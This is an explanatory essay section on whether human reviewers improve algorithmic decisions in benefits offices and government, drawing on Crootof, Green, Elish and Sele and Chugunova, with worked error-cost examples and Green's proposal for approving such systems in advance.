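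### What the reviewer is there to do

All this assumes that the reviewer's purpose is to make decisions more accurate. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person in the loop:

| Role | What it could mean in a benefits office |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and outputs that don't fit the case |
| Resilience | Take over when the software fails, or stop it |
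| Justificatory | Give the claimant reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person instead of a file |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision |
| Stand-in | Show the public that somebody is doing something |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a person |
| Interface | Help claimants deal with the system |

Only the corrective role depends directly on the reviewer's overrides being right more often than wrong. A lawmaker could knowingly accept less accurate decisions for the sake of another role. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely say which role they want the reviewer to play, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer is succeeding. Lawmakers' usual mistake is to see something the software does badly and add a person who does it well, without considering how working with the software changes what that person can do.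 Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

### Facts the model lacks

The strongest argument for the corrective role is that a reviewer can have information the model lacks. Researchers call these "broken leg" cases, after the psychologist Paul Meehl's example in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. Petrie's leaving date is this kind of information, and the Allegheny screeners who resisted wrong scores could draw on the caller's account.

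However, an office can often give the missing fact to the software. Under the rule table for Petrie's office, the software already requests a payslip when two records conflict. Once it can also read the reply, a reviewer no longer has to supply the fact that the old job ended in March. The reviewer then has an advantage only with facts that nobody thought to collect and claimants whose circumstances don't fit any question on the form.

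People also see exceptions to a model's predictions where there are none. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites several studies in which people's overrides tended to make decisions worse. The possibility of catching a real exception is therefore a much stronger reason to keep a reviewer who talks to claimants or can obtain new documents than to keep one who looks at the same data as a more accurate model.

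### Rare and severe errors

Average accuracy counts all errors equally, but a wrong stoppage can make someone lose her home. If a wrong stoppage costs 2,000 euros and a wrongly continued payment costs 500, Petrie's reviewer prevents more harm than he causes as long as more than about 3 percent of flags are wrong. That threshold would be 12 percent if both errors counted equally. Including the 30 euros that each review costs raises it from 3 to about 5 percent. The severity of wrong stoppages is therefore a good reason to keep him for longer as the model improves, but not indefinitely.

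The calculation assumes the reviewer catches severe errors as often as mild ones. Sele and Chugunova (2024) found a reason to doubt this in *Putting a human in the loop*. They asked 292 people, many of them university students in Zurich, to predict how American school students had ranked in a maths test. For each group of five profiles, participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person, knowing the two were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and others could adjust it.

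Participants chose to use the model 66 percent of the time when they had to submit its predictions unchanged, and 73 percent of the time when they could adjust them. But their adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. They adjusted 60 percent of the model's least accurate predictions, compared with 64 percent of the others, and made smaller changes to the least accurate ones.

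The loss of accuracy was small, and the participants had no information beyond what the model used, so they could hardly have known which students had done surprisingly well or badly. Still, many reviewers work under the same conditions, and the experiment suggests that they can't be relied on to catch a model's serious errors. The higher acceptance was among the people using the advice, not the students whose results they were predicting.

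Human review can still be mandatory for categories of cases where severe harm is foreseeable, and checking random samples can expose a mistake that the software repeats in hundreds of files. The risk of severe harm is therefore a reason to keep some human checks, but not to have a person check every recommendation.

### Someone who can listen

Some people object to automated decisions even when they are accurate. They argue that being judged by a model reduces a person to the data about her and makes her an object. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim that a human reviewer solves this. In the strong version, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. In the weaker version, the reviewer has to do something for the affected person, such as hear her account, consider her circumstances or let her contest the result.

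The strong version implies, awkwardly, that a Cigna doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a denial showed the patient respect. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, calls the idea that automated decisions are inherently degrading "anachronistic". The weaker version is more convincing, but it requires a person who listens, and checking a score does not provide that. An office could meet this requirement by having someone phone every claimant before stopping a payment, or by offering a prompt hearing afterwards, even if nobody reviewed the other outputs.

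Affected people tend to want a human involved. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by researchers in the field, reports that they and the wider public feel more comfortable with AI when a person takes part. They expect that person to consider individual circumstances, explain the decision and perhaps reconsider it. According to the overview, these expectations can be false. If a doctor approves an AI's diagnosis but can't explain or change it, her presence makes patients trust the system more than they should. These attitudes may change as people get used to AI.

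Some affected people may prefer the software alone if it is more accurate. Suppose it would wrongly stop payments to 1 in 100 eligible claimants, and that adding a reviewer would raise this to 2 in 100. A claimant who is mainly afraid of losing her flat has good reason to choose the software, and it would be odd to tell her that her dignity requires the greater risk. A claimant with unusual circumstances might reasonably choose the reviewer, because the average error rate is weak evidence about their own case.

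None of the studies described here asked affected people to choose between known error rates like these. Sele and Chugunova's study comes closest. Its participants preferred the model's advice, but when asked how often a human should monitor algorithms in important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average. They may not have known that human adjustments had made their own predictions worse, or they may have thought the loss of accuracy was acceptable.

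### Someone to answer for the decision

Another reason to keep a reviewer is that a model can't be sued, disciplined or made to apologise. But it's fair to hold a person responsible for a decision only if they could have changed it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the people who designed it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

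One of Elish's examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian, and its built-in automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Elish doesn't argue that such operators are blameless. The safety driver had been looking down. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made the 1979 accident worse by shutting off cooling pumps, but their control room had no direct indicator of the water level, which they needed to know.

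Green describes a similar case in which Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective had made mistakes, but the chief and the vendors had decided to give him such a system.

Operators do not always take the blame when an automated system fails. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on the manufacturer and its software. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had worked for months before the accidents became widely known.

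Accountability is a weak reason to keep a reviewer who lacks time or information, because his signature can make it harder to hold anyone else responsible. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting legal liability to the people who design and create AI products. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* argues that the law should assign responsibility according to what each arrangement lets the human do. In a benefits office, a named manager could answer for the model, the threshold and the staffing without reading any files. The reviewer would answer only for what he could have found out and changed.

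### Green's alternative

Green thinks governments rely on human oversight to justify tools they should not be using. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions. He argues that most research shows people can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security and shift blame to front-line staff. Better reviewers would not fully solve the problem, because a reviewer who corrected every error could still make an unjust programme run more smoothly.

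Green also sees a contradiction in asking for both a consistent machine and a human with discretion. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence.

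He would not simply remove the reviewers. Instead, an agency would have to justify the whole arrangement before adopting it. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | People only |
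| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Under this scheme, a more accurate model is a reason to automate some decisions but not others. Software alone could check Tomas Novak's savings against the limit, and too much human involvement might make the result worse. A person would still decide whether stopping his payment would cause exceptional hardship.

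If the agency wanted people and an algorithm to work together, it would have to test the combination beforehand, first with members of the public and then with its own staff. It would have to publish the evidence and get approval from the public or an elected body before going ahead. Green models the approval requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The agency would also have to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

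Green's view of the evidence now looks too pessimistic. In results published since 2022, judges in the Wisconsin bail trial were more accurate than the score they were given, and radiologists in the MASAI trial worked well with AI. But both trials tested people and software together, which is what Green asks agencies to do.

His proposal also has weaknesses. Approving a system in advance can't correct an error in one claimant's file, and the people approving it can't foresee a change in payroll software. They can also be misled, as when Australia's Cabinet considered a Robodebt proposal that didn't mention income averaging. Publication would make such an omission harder to hide, though someone outside the agency would still have to read the report. The proposal also covers only governments, and banks have no council that could approve their systems.

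The main effect on the larger benefits office would be having to publish its results. Councillors would learn that human review had nearly tripled the number of errors. The office would then have to improve the review, limit it to cases where staff can find something new, or explain what claimants gain from it that justifies 144 extra errors.
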